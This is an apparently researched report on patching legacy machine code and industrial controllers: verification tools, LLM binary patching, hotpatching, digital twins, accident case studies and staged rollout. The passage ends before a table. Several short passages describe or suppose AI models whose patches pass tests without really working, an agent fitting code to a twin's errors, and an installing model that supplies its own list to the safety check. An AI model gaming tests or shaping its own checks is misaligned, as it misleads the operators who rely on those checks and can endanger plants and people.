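According to DARPA (2019), when the Assured Micropatching programme (AMP) began, engineers patched machine code by working out the program's structure, then writing and testing a patch by hand, with little assurance that the system would still work as intended. AMP aimed to replace this with micropatches, which change as few bytes as necessary and come with a proof that the rest of the system's behaviour is unchanged.

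The three steps are finding the faulty machine code, proposing a patch, and checking the patch. DARPA's *Assured MicroPatching (AMP) Program* (2025) lists tools for each step. VIBES, from the engineering company Draper, takes a fix written as source code and fits it into the existing program. It uses formal verification to prove that the patch makes only the intended change, according to Draper's *How to Deal with Legacy Software Vulnerabilities*. PATE, from the company Galois, helps an engineer interactively verify what a patch changes.

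The contractor Assured Information Security planted flaws in embedded devices for the demonstrations, including the type of computer that controls heavy truck engines, and other teams tried to repair them. In November 2023 students and engineers met for a hackathon at the engine maker Cummins. Assured Information Security's *DARPA Researchers, Students and Industry Partners Demonstrate Micropatching to Secure Legacy Software* reports that they worked on simulated flaws in NASA rovers, satellites and Cummins engine controllers, with little prior knowledge of the code. One team, assigned a bug that made rovers miscalculate temperature messages, produced 16 patches in two days. Some were apparently alternative fixes for the same bug, and the account doesn't give the number proved correct.

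According to DARPA's 2025 summary, the proofs cut the time to test and deploy a patched system from months to days. That was the programme's original goal, and the summary cites no case in which anyone measured it. The partners also had an advantage over most operators, because a manufacturer such as Cummins can sign patches for its own controllers and a factory that bought them cannot.

### Comparing old and patched machine code

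The most detailed public results come from Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *VeriBin*, whose work AMP funded. Their tool compares the machine code of a function before and after a patch. Their running example, shown here as source code for readability, stores a value at position `a` of a table with 1,024 places:

`Old: if (a >= 1024) return -1;`

`New: if (a >= 1024 || a < 0) return -1;`

The old check let negative positions through. The patched function rejects them and should otherwise do exactly what it did before. Write A_old and A_new for the sets of inputs that the two versions accept. Wu and colleagues call a patch "safe to apply" if it meets two conditions:

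- A_new ⊆ A_old, so the patched function accepts nothing that the old one rejected.
- For every input in A_new, both versions have the same output. "Output" covers the returned value, anything the function writes outside its own workspace, and every call it makes to another function.

Like IBM's test generator for COBOL, the tool uses symbolic execution to follow the paths through each version, and passes the comparisons to an SMT solver. This is regression verification in which the only permitted change, fixed in advance, is that the patched version may reject more inputs.

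Taken literally, the definition also allows a patch that rejects everything, because A_new is then empty and both conditions hold. The faulty OpenSC patch that refused every valid file name would qualify. Wu and colleagues also note that the tool doesn't check whether the flaw is gone or whether the function still meets its deadlines. An operator needs to test both separately, and also test that the patched function still accepts valid input.

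Within those limits, the tool correctly classified 80 of the 86 patches it could handle (93 percent), and none of its six errors approved an unsafe patch. It could not handle the other 39 of the 125 patches, mostly because it ran out of time or memory. It could still approve an unsafe patch, since it follows each loop only once and uses rules of thumb to recognise which routes reject an input.

Only 32 of the 86 patches met the strict definition. Another 18 were acceptable once an analyst had answered questions about the differences, which took about 15 minutes per patch by the researchers' estimate. The tool's approval depends on those answers. For example, one patch replaced an old cipher with a stronger one in a program that encrypts log messages and sends them to other devices. If the analyst accepts the ciphers as equivalent, the tool approves the patch, but a receiver that still expects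 the old cipher could no longer read the log.

### Are smaller patches safer?

DARPA favors small patches because changing fewer bytes leaves less room for side effects and makes a proof more feasible. An edit that leaves all other code and data at their old addresses can't break references to them, and a checker such as VeriBin has to examine only the functions that changed. But the difficulty of the proof depends mainly on those functions. Wu and colleagues found that their tool ran out of time or memory on complex functions, whatever the size of the patch, so a one-byte fix in a huge function can be as hard to verify as a rewrite.

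A small fix in source code can cause large changes in machine code. In one of the VeriBin cases, a patch added one size check to a program that reads images. The compiler responded by enlarging the function's workspace by 16 bytes, which moved its local variables to new positions. VeriBin correctly classified the shift as harmless, but a byte-by-byte comparison would have shown changes throughout the function.

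The same effect can do damage when nobody has the source. The usual workaround is to run a decompiler, which reconstructs approximate C code from machine code, then edit the C and recompile it. *SCRIBE* (Dai, Priyadarshan and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw whose fix changes one variable name. The decompiler got the layout of some data wrong, so recompiling its output moved that data and corrupted the function's memory. None of 18 volunteers installed the fix within 30 minutes using ordinary tools.

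Small changes can be malicious too. In 2024 developers found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression package widely used on Linux. Part of it replaced one processor instruction with a call to a hidden function. The change did not appear in the program's ordinary source code and was too small to stand out in a count of changed bytes. VeriBin flagged the extra call when Wu and colleagues compared the two versions.

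### Language models and machine code

Dai and colleagues' tool, SCRIBE, solves the layout problem by reading the positions of variables from the original program and forcing the compiler to keep them. It then puts the new function into the old program and leaves everything else in place. The researchers used it to fix 13 of 14 published flaws in two collections of Linux utilities.

They also gave three of those flaws to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three attempts at each. The models succeeded in all 27 attempts with SCRIBE and in none without it. Without the tool, their first patches were usually right but failed the tests because of the decompiler's errors, so the models dropped them and tried worse ones. The human volunteers did the same. Both people and models can therefore abandon a correct fix when tests fail for unrelated reasons.

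The models were given the official fix and only had to transfer it to decompiled code, which is much easier than working out a repair. The evaluation ran the programs' test suites and confirmed that the known crash no longer occurred, but did not prove the patches correct. The programs were desktop software, not firmware. Even with SCRIBE, about one in five functions from the better of two decompilers failed to compile or failed their tests.

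Newer models may not need a decompiler for very small programs. Chacón Sartori (*Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?*, 2026) gave six models programs of about 1,500 bytes, written out as ones and zeros, with a short request for a change. The models had no tools and one attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 491 of 500 runs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 48 percent, or 98 percent when the prompt also listed the machine code as readable instructions. The other four models never got above 38 percent.

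Claude failed in 11 of 1,000 runs. In ten of those failures, its result differed from the compiler's version by one bit, and eight of the ten involved the same sort of range check. Suppose a program rejects readings above 65 and must be patched to reject readings below 16 as well. A compiler can do both checks at once by subtracting 16 and rejecting any result above 49. A reading of 10 gives −6. If the processor treats the result as unsigned, meaning it can't be negative, −6 becomes 4,294,967,290 and the program rejects the reading. If the processor treats the result as signed, −6 is below 49 and the program accepts the reading. A single bit selects the type of comparison, and Claude left it on "signed", so the patched program still accepted low readings. A test with only high readings would have missed the error.

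When Chacón Sartori repeated these range-check requests, the same prompt usually produced a correct edit on some attempts and a wrong one on others. Each edit was checked with only five to eight hidden tests, and some passed for the wrong reason. Asked to reverse a condition, one model swapped the two messages the program prints and left the condition unchanged. In a larger program, any other code that relied on the condition would still get the old result. A 2-megabyte firmware image is more than a thousand times the size of these programs. Most of the requests for new logic also relied on blank space that the researcher's compiler settings had left after each function.

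Other work uses models to read machine code. *Empirical Study of Code Large Language Models for Binary Security Patch Detection* (2025) tested 19 models on recognising security patches in 19,448 samples. It found that decompiled code resembles source code far more closely than assembly does, which is a reason to give models decompiled code. *Locate, Then Reason* (2026) addresses whether firmware already contains a particular fix, which many operators need to know first. Its method needs the public source patch and sample builds with and without that patch, so it suits a product's open-source components better than the manufacturer's private code.

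Little other work is public, and no published study appears to have used a model to patch an industrial controller's firmware and then proved that the rest of the controller's behaviour was unchanged.

### Patching controllers while they run

Hotpatching tools patch a device without stopping it. They typically put the new code in unused memory and redirect the program to it. The published tools add very little delay, although the figures below measure slightly different things.

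| System | What the researchers patched | Flaws fixed | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| RapidPatch (2022) | Firmware on several types of small chip | Over 90% | Under 8 µs on average |
| ICSPatch (2022) | Control programs on two WAGO PLCs | All 24 test programs | 0.05–17.4 µs per scan |
| AutoPatch (2024) | Firmware on four devices | Over 90% | Under 12.7 µs on average |
| StackPatch (2025) | Medical devices, software PLCs and others | 102 published flaws | Under 260 clock cycles |
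| Patchlings (2026) | An automotive controller board | Several published flaws | 3.3–3.9 µs |

A microsecond (µs) is a millionth of a second, a tiny fraction of a PLC scan, so the delay is rarely the obstacle, though the patch may still be wrong.

RapidPatch runs each patch in a small interpreter on the device, so the same patch works on different chips. According to He and colleagues, 56 percent of the patches need no further testing, because they only read memory and decide whether a function may proceed, and the interpreter stops them from writing anything or looping forever. Such a patch could still reject valid requests, and He and colleagues list patches with faulty logic as an open problem.

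*ICSPatch* (Rajput, Doumanidis and Maniatakos, 2022) patches a control program without its source code. It does not patch firmware. An engineer first reproduces the fault on a spare PLC. The tool copies the spare's memory into a simulator, traces the bad value back to where it enters the control program, and fills in a template patch, usually a limit on that value. The engineer has to supply the limit. The tool then simulates a scan to check that the patch doesn't loop forever or write where it shouldn't, and installs it on the working PLC if the memory there matches the spare's. Switching the program over to the patch takes less than half a microsecond.

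The researchers also connected a real PLC to a simulated desalination plant. The fault crashed the unpatched controller and the plant's output fell, but output stayed normal with the patch. However, the researchers wrote the 24 test programs themselves, using known types of flaw. They say the tool can't guarantee a correct patch, so process engineers must judge the patch on the spare, if the plant has one. The patch also exists only in working memory, so a restart would presumably bring the old program back.

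These tools depend heavily on the hardware. *HERA*, an early system from 2021, uses a debugging feature of certain ARM chips that the WAGO controllers lack. *Kintsugi* (Mackensen, Niesler and colleagues, 2025) addresses firmware that runs from RAM. *AutoPatch* (2024) generates its patches automatically. *Dynamic Vulnerability Patching for Heterogeneous Embedded Systems Using Stack Frame Reconstruction* (2025) introduced StackPatch, which relies on a mechanism common to most small processors to cover more of them.

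Patchlings, from the University of California, Irvine, and the car-parts maker Bosch, goes furthest in limiting what a patch can disturb. Each patch applies only to the tasks the engineer names, and each task has a reserve of time. If the reserve is 50 microseconds and the patch may need 20, the system deducts 20 and waits for the remaining 30, so the task's timing stays within what engineers have already approved. The system stores patches in flash memory, where they survive a restart. It adds new patches without erasing old ones, so a power cut can't destroy a working patch.

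The researchers expect this to shorten the months of re-validation that a firmware change in a car normally requires. They think the approach would also suit industrial controllers, though they tested it only on the automotive board. But developers have to build Patchlings into the source code before they install the firmware, so it can't help with a controller already in the field whose source code is gone.

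## Testing on simulators and digital twins

Proofs about PLC programs leave out the machinery, so they cannot show whether a tank will overflow after a patch delays a valve. Engineers may not experiment on the plant itself, so to test for such physical effects they build substitutes that react to the controller as the plant would. Most of these substitutes are partly or wholly software.

### What counts as a digital twin

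Vendors use "digital twin" for almost any computer model, and official definitions differ in strictness. *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, defines a twin as an electronic representation of a real-world entity, which may be physical, like a building, or non-physical, like a process. That definition would include a pump-station model that an engineer built in 2009 and never updated.

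The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Digital twin* (2023), defines the term more narrowly. Its definition, quoted in *What is a digital twin?* by nima, a British building-information body, says a twin needs data connections that allow "convergence between the physical and digital states at an appropriate rate of synchronisation". The 2009 model does not meet this definition because no data flows into it. The appropriate rate depends on the job. Weekly readings might be enough to track scale in a pipe, while a motor may need thousands of readings a second.

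The standard requires the twin's state, meaning its tank level, valve positions and temperatures, to follow the plant's. A twin can meet this requirement and still wrongly predict how the plant would behave after a patch changes its control program.

### How much of the test equipment is real

A digital twin is a model linked to one particular plant, but the faults a test can expose depend more on how much real equipment the test includes than on that link.

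| Set-up | Controller | Plant | Faults in a patch it can expose | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Its logic, rewritten or run on an ordinary computer | Simulated | Wrong control decisions and their physical effects | Firmware quirks, slow scans |
| Emulated controller | The actual program on imitated hardware | Simulated | Crashes and memory errors as well | Exact timing, electrical faults |
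| Hardware-in-the-loop rig | Real | Simulated | Slow scans and firmware quirks as well | Anything the plant model gets wrong |
| Physical testbed | Real | Real, usually small | Sticking valves, relay delays, electrical noise | Effects of full scale, dangerous states |

Suppose a patch to a reversible motor's control program turns the forward output off in one scan and the reverse output on in the next, 10 milliseconds later. If the forward relay takes 30 milliseconds to open and the reverse relay closes at once, both circuits are live for about 20 milliseconds, which can short the supply. A simulator that assumes relays switch instantly will miss this fault, but one that models the delay will catch it, as will a testbed with the same relays as the plant. If a patch makes the scan overrun its time limit, a simulator on a fast desktop computer will probably miss it, so an engineer needs to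 test the patch on the real controller.

*Sandbox-Enabled Digital Twin for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a twin that runs an unmodified copy of OpenPLC, an open-source PLC system, in the emulator QEMU and connects its inputs and outputs to a separate simulation of a small standard power grid. The researchers recorded the grid's behaviour and four indirect signals of the controller's internal activity on the same clock. They tracked the internal signals because most twins treat the controller as a black box, so a flaw inside it goes unnoticed until it disturbs the plant. A patch that leaks a little memory on every scan would appear to work correctly in a black-box twin until the controller ran out of memory.

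In a hardware-in-the-loop rig, a computer calculates each sensor's reading, sends matching electrical signals to the real controller's input terminals, and reads the controller's outputs. The ICSPatch researchers used such a rig for their simulated desalination plant. A rig has to run in real time because nobody can speed up the controller's clock, so a six-hour chemical batch takes six hours to test, while a simulator may run hundreds of batches overnight.

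Physical testbeds are the most faithful to real systems but the hardest to obtain. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) accepts that real devices and processes would be better, but calls them a barrier for researchers and uses a digital twin for the industrial process. Because the paper studies how intruders move through a company's network, a simplified process matters less there than it would for a patch to a valve controller. *A Roadmap to Available ICS Datasets and Testbeds for Cybersecurity Research* (2026) describes a twin of a cocoa process for teaching and a twin of a filling plant for training attack detectors. Neither was built to approve changes to a working plant.

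### Trying a change on a twin

*Security-Enhancing Digital Twins* (2023) lists patch testing among the uses of a twin. *Change Management using Generative Modeling on Digital Twins* (2023) sets out a procedure for it:

1. Build a copy of the device in the cloud.
2. Record the inputs that the real device receives in normal use before the update. These form the core of the tests.
3. Run the patched copy on those inputs, along with tests that people write by hand.
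4. Train machine-learning models on the recorded data and use them to generate many more test scenarios.
5. Release the patch to the real device only after this testing.

The researchers demonstrated this on office-type computers and on small internet-connected devices, not on a plant.

Step 2 is harder for a plant controller than for a nightly payroll job. Replaying old inputs works for payroll because yesterday's timesheets don't depend on today's program, but a controller's inputs depend on its outputs. If the patched program closes a valve ten seconds later than the old one did, the recorded level readings still show the tank as it was with the earlier closing. The plant model therefore has to calculate new readings from the patched program's own commands.

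Engineers have to disconnect the digital twin from live data when the test begins, because the real plant is still running the old program. From then on, the twin is an ordinary simulator, with a realistic starting point and recent settings that came from the live connection.

A plant's physical limits give engineers a way to judge its software that most business software lacks. An engineer can say that a tank must not overflow or a boiler exceed its rated pressure without knowing why the old program was written as it was. *BALLAST* (2026) builds on this with a digital twin that acts as a "safety oracle", intended to certify an automated defence as safe before it touches the plant. The paper notes that twins usually only monitor or diagnose, and that the few that act do so by adjusting process control. Its defences are network changes, not patches, but a twin would have the same role for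 an AI-applied patch, as the last check before software changes something physical with no person in between.

No plant operator appears to have published how many faulty patches a digital twin caught and how many it missed. The best evidence on missed faults comes from accidents.

### The part that Ariane 5's engineers simulated

Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up on its first flight on 4 June 1996. Its engineers had run many complete simulated flights on a rig in which the main computer and much of the other equipment were real. But software modules stood in for the two inertial reference units, which measure the rocket's motion.

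The real units carried software from the older Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after ignition, that software tried to store a value related to horizontal speed in a 16-bit field, which holds at most 32,767. Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 did, so the number did not fit. Both units ran the same code, so both shut down. The main computer mistook diagnostic data from one of them for flight data and swung the nozzles hard over. The calculation that failed was there because Ariane 4 had needed it, but it had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

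The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the engineers could have included almost the whole unit in the simulations, and that this could have exposed the fault. They had left the units out partly because they considered them already qualified, and partly because the units ran on a faster cycle than the rig, which made them awkward to connect. Earlier tests of the units by themselves had not used Ariane 5's flight path. When engineers later ran the unit's software against the recorded flight path, it failed in the same way.

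The rig could show how the rocket steered with healthy units, but the simulated units did not contain the fault. The owner of a legacy plant is likely to face the same temptation, since engineers feel safest using a simple model for parts that have worked well for forty years.

### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a model behaves like the real system. To check it, engineers feed the model the valve commands and pump speeds from a past period, let it run without correction, and compare its predictions with the recorded readings. They then adjust uncertain values, such as pipe friction, until the predictions match the readings. The check is only convincing if they repeat it on a different period, because a model with enough adjustable values can match almost any single record.

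A digital twin can become inaccurate as the equipment it models ages. For example, water enters a small tank at 50 litres a second while the outlet is shut. The tank's floor area is 10 square metres, so the level rises 5 millimetres a second. The controller starts to close the inlet valve at 3.0 metres, and the tank overflows at 3.2. When engineers built the twin, the valve took 40 seconds to close. If the flow falls evenly as the valve closes, the level rises another 10 centimetres and peaks at 3.10 metres. The valve has aged and now takes 70 seconds to close, so the real peak is 3.175 metres. Nobody has noticed the change because the tank has not overflowed.

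Then a patch smooths the level reading to remove electrical noise, which delays the controller's response by 10 seconds and adds 5 centimetres.

| | Peak in the twin | Peak in the real tank |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 3.10 m | 3.175 m |
| Patched program | 3.15 m | 3.225 m, overflows |

A patch can pass its tests on a digital twin and still flood the plant floor if the twin no longer matches the plant. Engineers call this gradual divergence drift. It happens as valves stick, pumps wear, and workers replace pipes without telling whoever maintains the model.

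Live data can hide a twin's drift as well as correct it. If the twin takes a fresh level reading every second, its error at any moment never exceeds about 2 millimetres, even though its prediction of the peak is 75 millimetres too low. On a screen, the twin's levels and the plant's would almost overlap, and only a long run without correction would reveal the problem. *HAVE* (2026), on twins built for security, calls a mismatch between twin and reality a "contextual reality gap" and proposes active checks on the real machines to close it.

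Engineers can detect drift by comparing the model with data from normal operation. Dangerous states are harder to check because operators avoid them, which leaves few records to compare with the model. Its predictions then depend on its equations alone, in conditions where water may boil in a pipe or a pump may run dry. The simulator used to train operators at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant, could not show water rising in one vessel, the pressuriser, while the reactor's pressure fell. Operators saw this happen in the accident of March 1979. They took the high level to mean that the reactor had plenty of water and cut back its emergency cooling.

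On 10 August 1996 the power grid of western North America broke apart, and about 7.5 million customers lost power. Engineers later simulated the same sequence of failures in the standard model that planners had relied on to decide how much power the lines could safely carry. The simulated power swings died away and the grid stayed whole, whereas recordings of the real event showed the swings growing until the grid split. Dmitry Kosterev, Carson Taylor and William Mittelstadt, who published the comparison in 1999, reproduced the real event only after changing several parts of the model, including how generators respond to a change in speed and how customers' motors draw power.

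Accepted tolerances give some idea of how far simulators differ from real systems in ordinary conditions. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, treats a building energy model as calibrated if its typical hourly error is within 30 percent of average measured use. The 1985 American standard for nuclear training simulators was much tighter for steady operation, requiring the main readings to agree with the plant's within a few percent. For malfunctions, it mainly required readings to move in the expected direction, obey the laws of physics and set off the right alarms. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for digital twins used to approve control patches.

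### The Hatch shutdown

Even an accurate model covers only what its builders put in it. The Hatch nuclear plant near Baxley, Georgia, shows what can lie outside.

On 7 March 2008, an engineer from Southern Company, which ran the technology at a nuclear power plant, installed a software update on a computer in the plant's business network. Krebs (2008) reported in the Washington Post article *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* that the computer collected chemical and diagnostic data from one of the main control systems, and the update was meant to keep the data on both systems synchronized. When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system too. According to Krebs, safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in cooling water and shut down the reactor, Unit 2, for 48 hours.

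The plant's own notice that day, in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), describes a more serious event. Unit 2 was at full power at 2:46 p.m. when it lost its feedwater, which replaces the water the reactor boils into steam. The water level really did fall, and the reactor shut down automatically when the level reached 3 inches above the gauge's zero mark. Two emergency pumping systems started at 35 inches below zero. The level fell to about 60 inches below zero, still roughly 90 inches above the top of the fuel, before the pumps restored it. The flow from one of the systems swung up and down until operators took manual control.

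The notice lists the cause as still under investigation, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the story about the update. Chatham House's *Cyber Security at Civil Nuclear Facilities* repeats Krebs's version, in which the safety system misread a momentary zero. The recorded levels are hard to reconcile with a misreading alone. Both accounts would fit if the reset data led the control system to cut off the feedwater and the level then actually fell, but that is an inference that neither account states. A company spokeswoman said that the emergency systems worked as designed and that the plant was never in danger.

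A model of the reactor and its pumps could have shown very well what happens when feedwater stops, but not that restarting an office computer would stop it. A test copy of the office computer would presumably have installed the update and restarted without complaint. The fault appeared only when both machines were linked.

The spokeswoman told Krebs that company technicians already knew about two-way traffic between certain computers on the business and control networks. They had found it while looking for security weaknesses but had not yet corrected it. The engineer who installed the update did not know that the software synchronised the two machines, or that restarting one would reset the other. Plant engineers later physically removed the network connections between the affected servers.

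Chatham House says that a number of nuclear sites have undocumented or forgotten connections, some of which contractors installed. A modeller who works from the drawings will leave these out. Networks can also cause failures without any update. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 2006, excess network traffic apparently made two recirculation pumps and a PLC fail, and operators had to shut down Unit 3 by hand. A model that simulated the pumps and controllers perfectly but left out the network would not have predicted this.

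### The case for and against twins

The argument for twins is strongest where damage is irreversible. On a twin, engineers can repeatedly test what happens when a dam gate opens at the wrong moment, and they can run emergency code a thousand times in an afternoon even if it rarely runs in the real plant. A twin is also the only safe way to see how a patch physically affects a large plant, since a small testbed will not behave like a full-size boiler.

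Cost is the most common objection to this kind of testing, but *Change Management using Generative Modeling on Digital Twins* presents the twin as cheaper than keeping separate test equipment. If a plant has poor records, though, building a faithful model requires finding out how the plant works, which takes up the time of the few people who maintain it. Some test rigs are impossible to build at any reasonable price. The Bureau of Reclamation's dam system has no supported hardware, so a spare controller for a rig might have to be bought second-hand.

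False confidence is a bigger worry, particularly with AI-written patches. An agent that revises its code until it passes on the twin will fit the code to the twin's errors too. Asked to keep the tank as full as possible, it might raise the shut-off point to 3.09 metres. With the twin's 40-second valve, the level would peak at 3.19 metres, just under the rim, but with the real 70-second valve it would reach 3.265 metres and overflow. A human engineer could make the same mistake, but would probably leave more room for a sticky valve.

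The twin is also a program that nobody has proved correct. It can contain errors, as the PLC checkers can, and there is less to check it against, because the plant supplies data only from the conditions it has been in. A twin is therefore better at rejecting a patch than at approving one. If it shows an overflow, an engineer can investigate that specific event and find out whether the patch or the model caused it. A test that shows no problem may mean that the patch is sound, or that the model lacks the valve, network link or rare state that matters.

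The data connection that the ISO definition requires of a twin also creates a risk. At Hatch, a link that kept two computers in step let a restart on the business side reach the control system. A twin used for testing patches needs to receive data from the plant but not send any back. Chatham House recommends data diodes, devices that physically allow traffic in only one direction.

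## Staged rollout, rollback and the decision not to patch

A patch can pass every test and still fail in the live system, because the test system may lack a worn valve or forgotten network link that affects how the patch behaves. Operators limit the potential damage by restricting how many machines a bad patch can reach and how long it can run on them. In a staged rollout, they release a change to a few machines first and extend it to others only if those machines keep working properly. If they don't, operators roll the change back. Operators can also leave a flaw unpatched, temporarily or permanently, and protect the system with a compensating control such as network isolation.

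### How a staged rollout works

Suppose a bank wants to patch the software on 10,000 branch terminals. A staged rollout usually has these parts:

1. First group: the bank patches perhaps 100 terminals. Engineers often call them canaries, after the birds that miners carried to detect gas. The group should include every kind of terminal the bank owns, because new machines in the IT department won't reveal a fault that affects only ten-year-old ones.
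2. Health signals: the bank records crashes, restarts, error messages and response times, and compares them with those of unpatched terminals.
3. Waiting period: the patch runs long enough for slow faults to appear. If a patch leaks memory and takes nine days to fill a terminal, a one-day wait will miss it.
4. Stop rule: the bank decides in advance which readings will halt the rollout, and preferably lets software enforce the rule.
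5. Rollback: if the rule halts the rollout, the bank restores the old version on the patched terminals. Otherwise it moves on to 1,000 terminals, and then to the rest.

A stop rule can halt a harmless patch or let a harmful one through. Suppose 0.1 percent of a bank's terminals normally crash each day, and the bank halts the rollout if two or more of the first 100 patched terminals crash within a day. A harmless patch would trigger this rule about once in 200 rollouts. A patch that crashed 5 percent of terminals a day would trigger it 96 percent of the time. But a patch that raised the crash rate tenfold, to 1 percent a day, would get through about three times in four.

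Crash counts are a particularly poor way to judge AI-written patches. The patches that Le and colleagues examined usually stopped the crash, and the bad ones tended to break some narrow feature instead. A crash count won't show that a terminal is rejecting one valid type of account number, so the bank also needs to track measures such as the number of payments that terminals refuse.

### What a quiet first stage proves

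Let *p* be the chance that a patch fails in any one trial, such as a single transaction or a nightly run. If the trials are independent, the chance that *n* of them all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open, statisticians usually look for the *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

`(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n`

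The approximation, called the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 100 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 percent at 95 percent confidence. The true rate may well be zero, but the trials can't rule out a patch that fails one time in 33.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Example |
|---|---|---|
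| 3 | 63% | Three nights of a batch job |
| 38 | 7.6% | The clean cycles the IRS first required of its new tax engine |
| 100 | 3.0% | One transaction on each of 100 terminals |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | A nightly batch job for about eight years |

The first row uses the exact formula, since the approximation breaks down for very small numbers.

These limits are optimistic because trials are rarely independent. A hundred terminals that handle the same kinds of payment on the same day amount to far fewer than 100 independent trials. Suppose one terminal in a hundred has an old card reader, and the patch fails only on those terminals. A random first group of 100 has a 37 percent chance of including none of them. If the bank picks a newly refitted branch for its first group, it will probably miss them all.

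Only runs that reach the changed code count as trials. If a million payments pass through a patched program but only 40 use the patched branch, the bank has 40 trials and an upper limit on the failure rate of about 7 percent. If no payment uses the branch, the rollout provides no evidence about the patch, however long it lasts. To test rarely used code, such as a PLC's emergency shutdown, engineers have to trigger it deliberately on a simulator or during a planned stop.

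Staged rollout catches common faults much more easily than rare ones. A patch that crashes every machine will crash the first one, so even a tiny first group can prevent the largest disasters.

### Four failed changes

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, whose security software runs deep inside Windows, sent a small file of detection rules to its customers' Windows machines all at once, without trying it on a first group. One rule made the software read a 21st input value when the program supplied only 20, and the machines crashed. Microsoft estimated that the fault affected 8.5 million of them. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but a machine that crashes while starting up can't download a replacement, so staff had to repair many by hand.

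CrowdStrike released new versions of the program itself in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. It did not stage the rule files because it treated them as content, not code. Similar files had worked for four months, since March, but only because none of them had used the 21st value, so their record was no evidence that a file using it would work. Releasing the new file to ten machines first would have exposed the fault within minutes.

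Knight Capital, an American stock trading firm, staged its release in 2012 and still lost about $460 million in roughly 45 minutes. In late July, staff copied new code to its order-routing servers over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nothing went wrong that week because the new code was not yet in use. On 1 August, orders arrived with a marker that turned on the new feature. On the eighth server, the same marker still turned on a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the server sent out orders without tracking how many it had already filled.

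The Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight $12 million and found that it had no written rule requiring a second technician to check the installation. Automated emails had mentioned an error with the old function before the market opened, but nobody acted on them and no stop rule halted trading. Staff then tried to roll back by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been updated correctly, and the marker began turning on the old function there too.

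Microsoft made a different kind of error in July 2026, during maintenance on its network (this was separate from the Microsoft 365 outage that November). Its automation had a safety check but passed it the wrong list of devices. For example, a check might correctly find that a network can spare ten named routers, but that protects nothing if the automation then shuts down ten others. Nothing compared the devices the check had approved with those the automation was about to change. An AI-applied patch has the same weakness if the model that installs it also supplies the list to the safety check.

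In June 2012, staff at the Royal Bank of Scotland upgraded the scheduler, the software that runs the overnight batch jobs in the right order. When they noticed problems, they removed the upgrade without first testing the effects of removing it. The old and new versions were incompatible, and the removal did far more damage than the upgrade. At least 6.5 million UK customers had trouble seeing correct balances, withdrawing cash or making payments, and the disruption at Ulster Bank, part of the same group, continued into July. Regulators fined the group £56 million in 2014.

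A batch system recovers slowly because it has to catch up on missed work after it restarts. Suppose a bank's nightly jobs take eight hours and the bank has ten hours available each night. Four missed nights leave 32 hours of work, which takes 16 nights to clear at two spare hours a night, unless the bank also runs jobs during the day.

### Rollback when the data has changed

Rolling back a patch restores the old program but doesn't undo the patched program's changes to the data. If a patch widens a field in the master file, and the patched program rewrites the file that night, the old program can't read the result. The operator then also has to restore the file from before the patch and rerun every transaction since. Each extra night of the waiting period gives more evidence that the patch works, but adds a night of transactions to rerun if it doesn't. Many teams avoid part of the problem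 by first releasing a version that can read both formats and changing the format later.

### Where there is one mainframe or one plant

An operator with a single system cannot stage a rollout, so it most commonly installs patches during a maintenance window, a planned period when the system is stopped or idle. Parsons, writing for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, says well-run industrial sites normally install updates during stops that engineers have already planned. Plants seldom schedule windows for security updates alone, according to the industrial security company Claroty, so a patch usually has to wait for mechanical work.

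The time needed for rollback limits how much testing fits into a maintenance window. If a plant stops for eight hours, and installation takes two and rollback takes three, engineers have three hours for tests. By the end of the fifth hour they have to decide whether to keep the patch, because after that they can no longer undo it before the plant is due to restart.

Many plants run critical equipment from a pair of controllers. One is in charge, and the other copies its stored values and takes over if it fails. Engineers can patch the standby, switch control to it, and keep the old program on the first controller so they can switch back quickly. This rollout has only two stages, and the patched program controls all of that equipment from the moment of the switch. It also works only if the stored values mean the same thing to both programs, and some systems can't pair controllers running different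 versions. Once both controllers have the patch, the pair still protects against broken hardware but not against a mistake in the new code, just as Ariane 5's two identical units both failed from the same software error.

A mainframe is easier to divide into partitions, each with its own operating system. Several partitions can often share the same work, so staff can patch one while the others keep running. A program that rewrites a single master file is harder to split, so owners run the old and new versions in parallel, as the IRS planned to do with its tax engine.

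A patched controller can run in shadow alongside the one running the plant. It receives the plant's real sensor readings, and engineers record its commands without sending them to the machinery, because two controllers can't both operate one valve. This is a good way to find crashes, slow scans and obviously wrong commands, but like a replay of recorded readings, it can't show how the plant would respond to the patched program.

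### The deadlines in BOD 26-04

All of these methods take time, and the US government now limits how much time its civilian agencies have. On 10 June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, an order that those agencies must obey. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) gives two reasons for it: attackers use unpatched flaws, and AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and an attack on systems that lack it. The directive bases each deadline on four criteria:

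- Exposure: whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, meaning that outsiders can reach it over the internet.
- Known exploitation: whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV).
- Automation: whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack.
- Impact: whether the attacker gains total or only partial control of the machine.

CISA publishes the last three answers for every flaw that has a public identification number, and the agency has to work out exposure for itself. Netzer (2026), in *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04*, reproduces the directive's 16 combinations, which fit into a smaller table:

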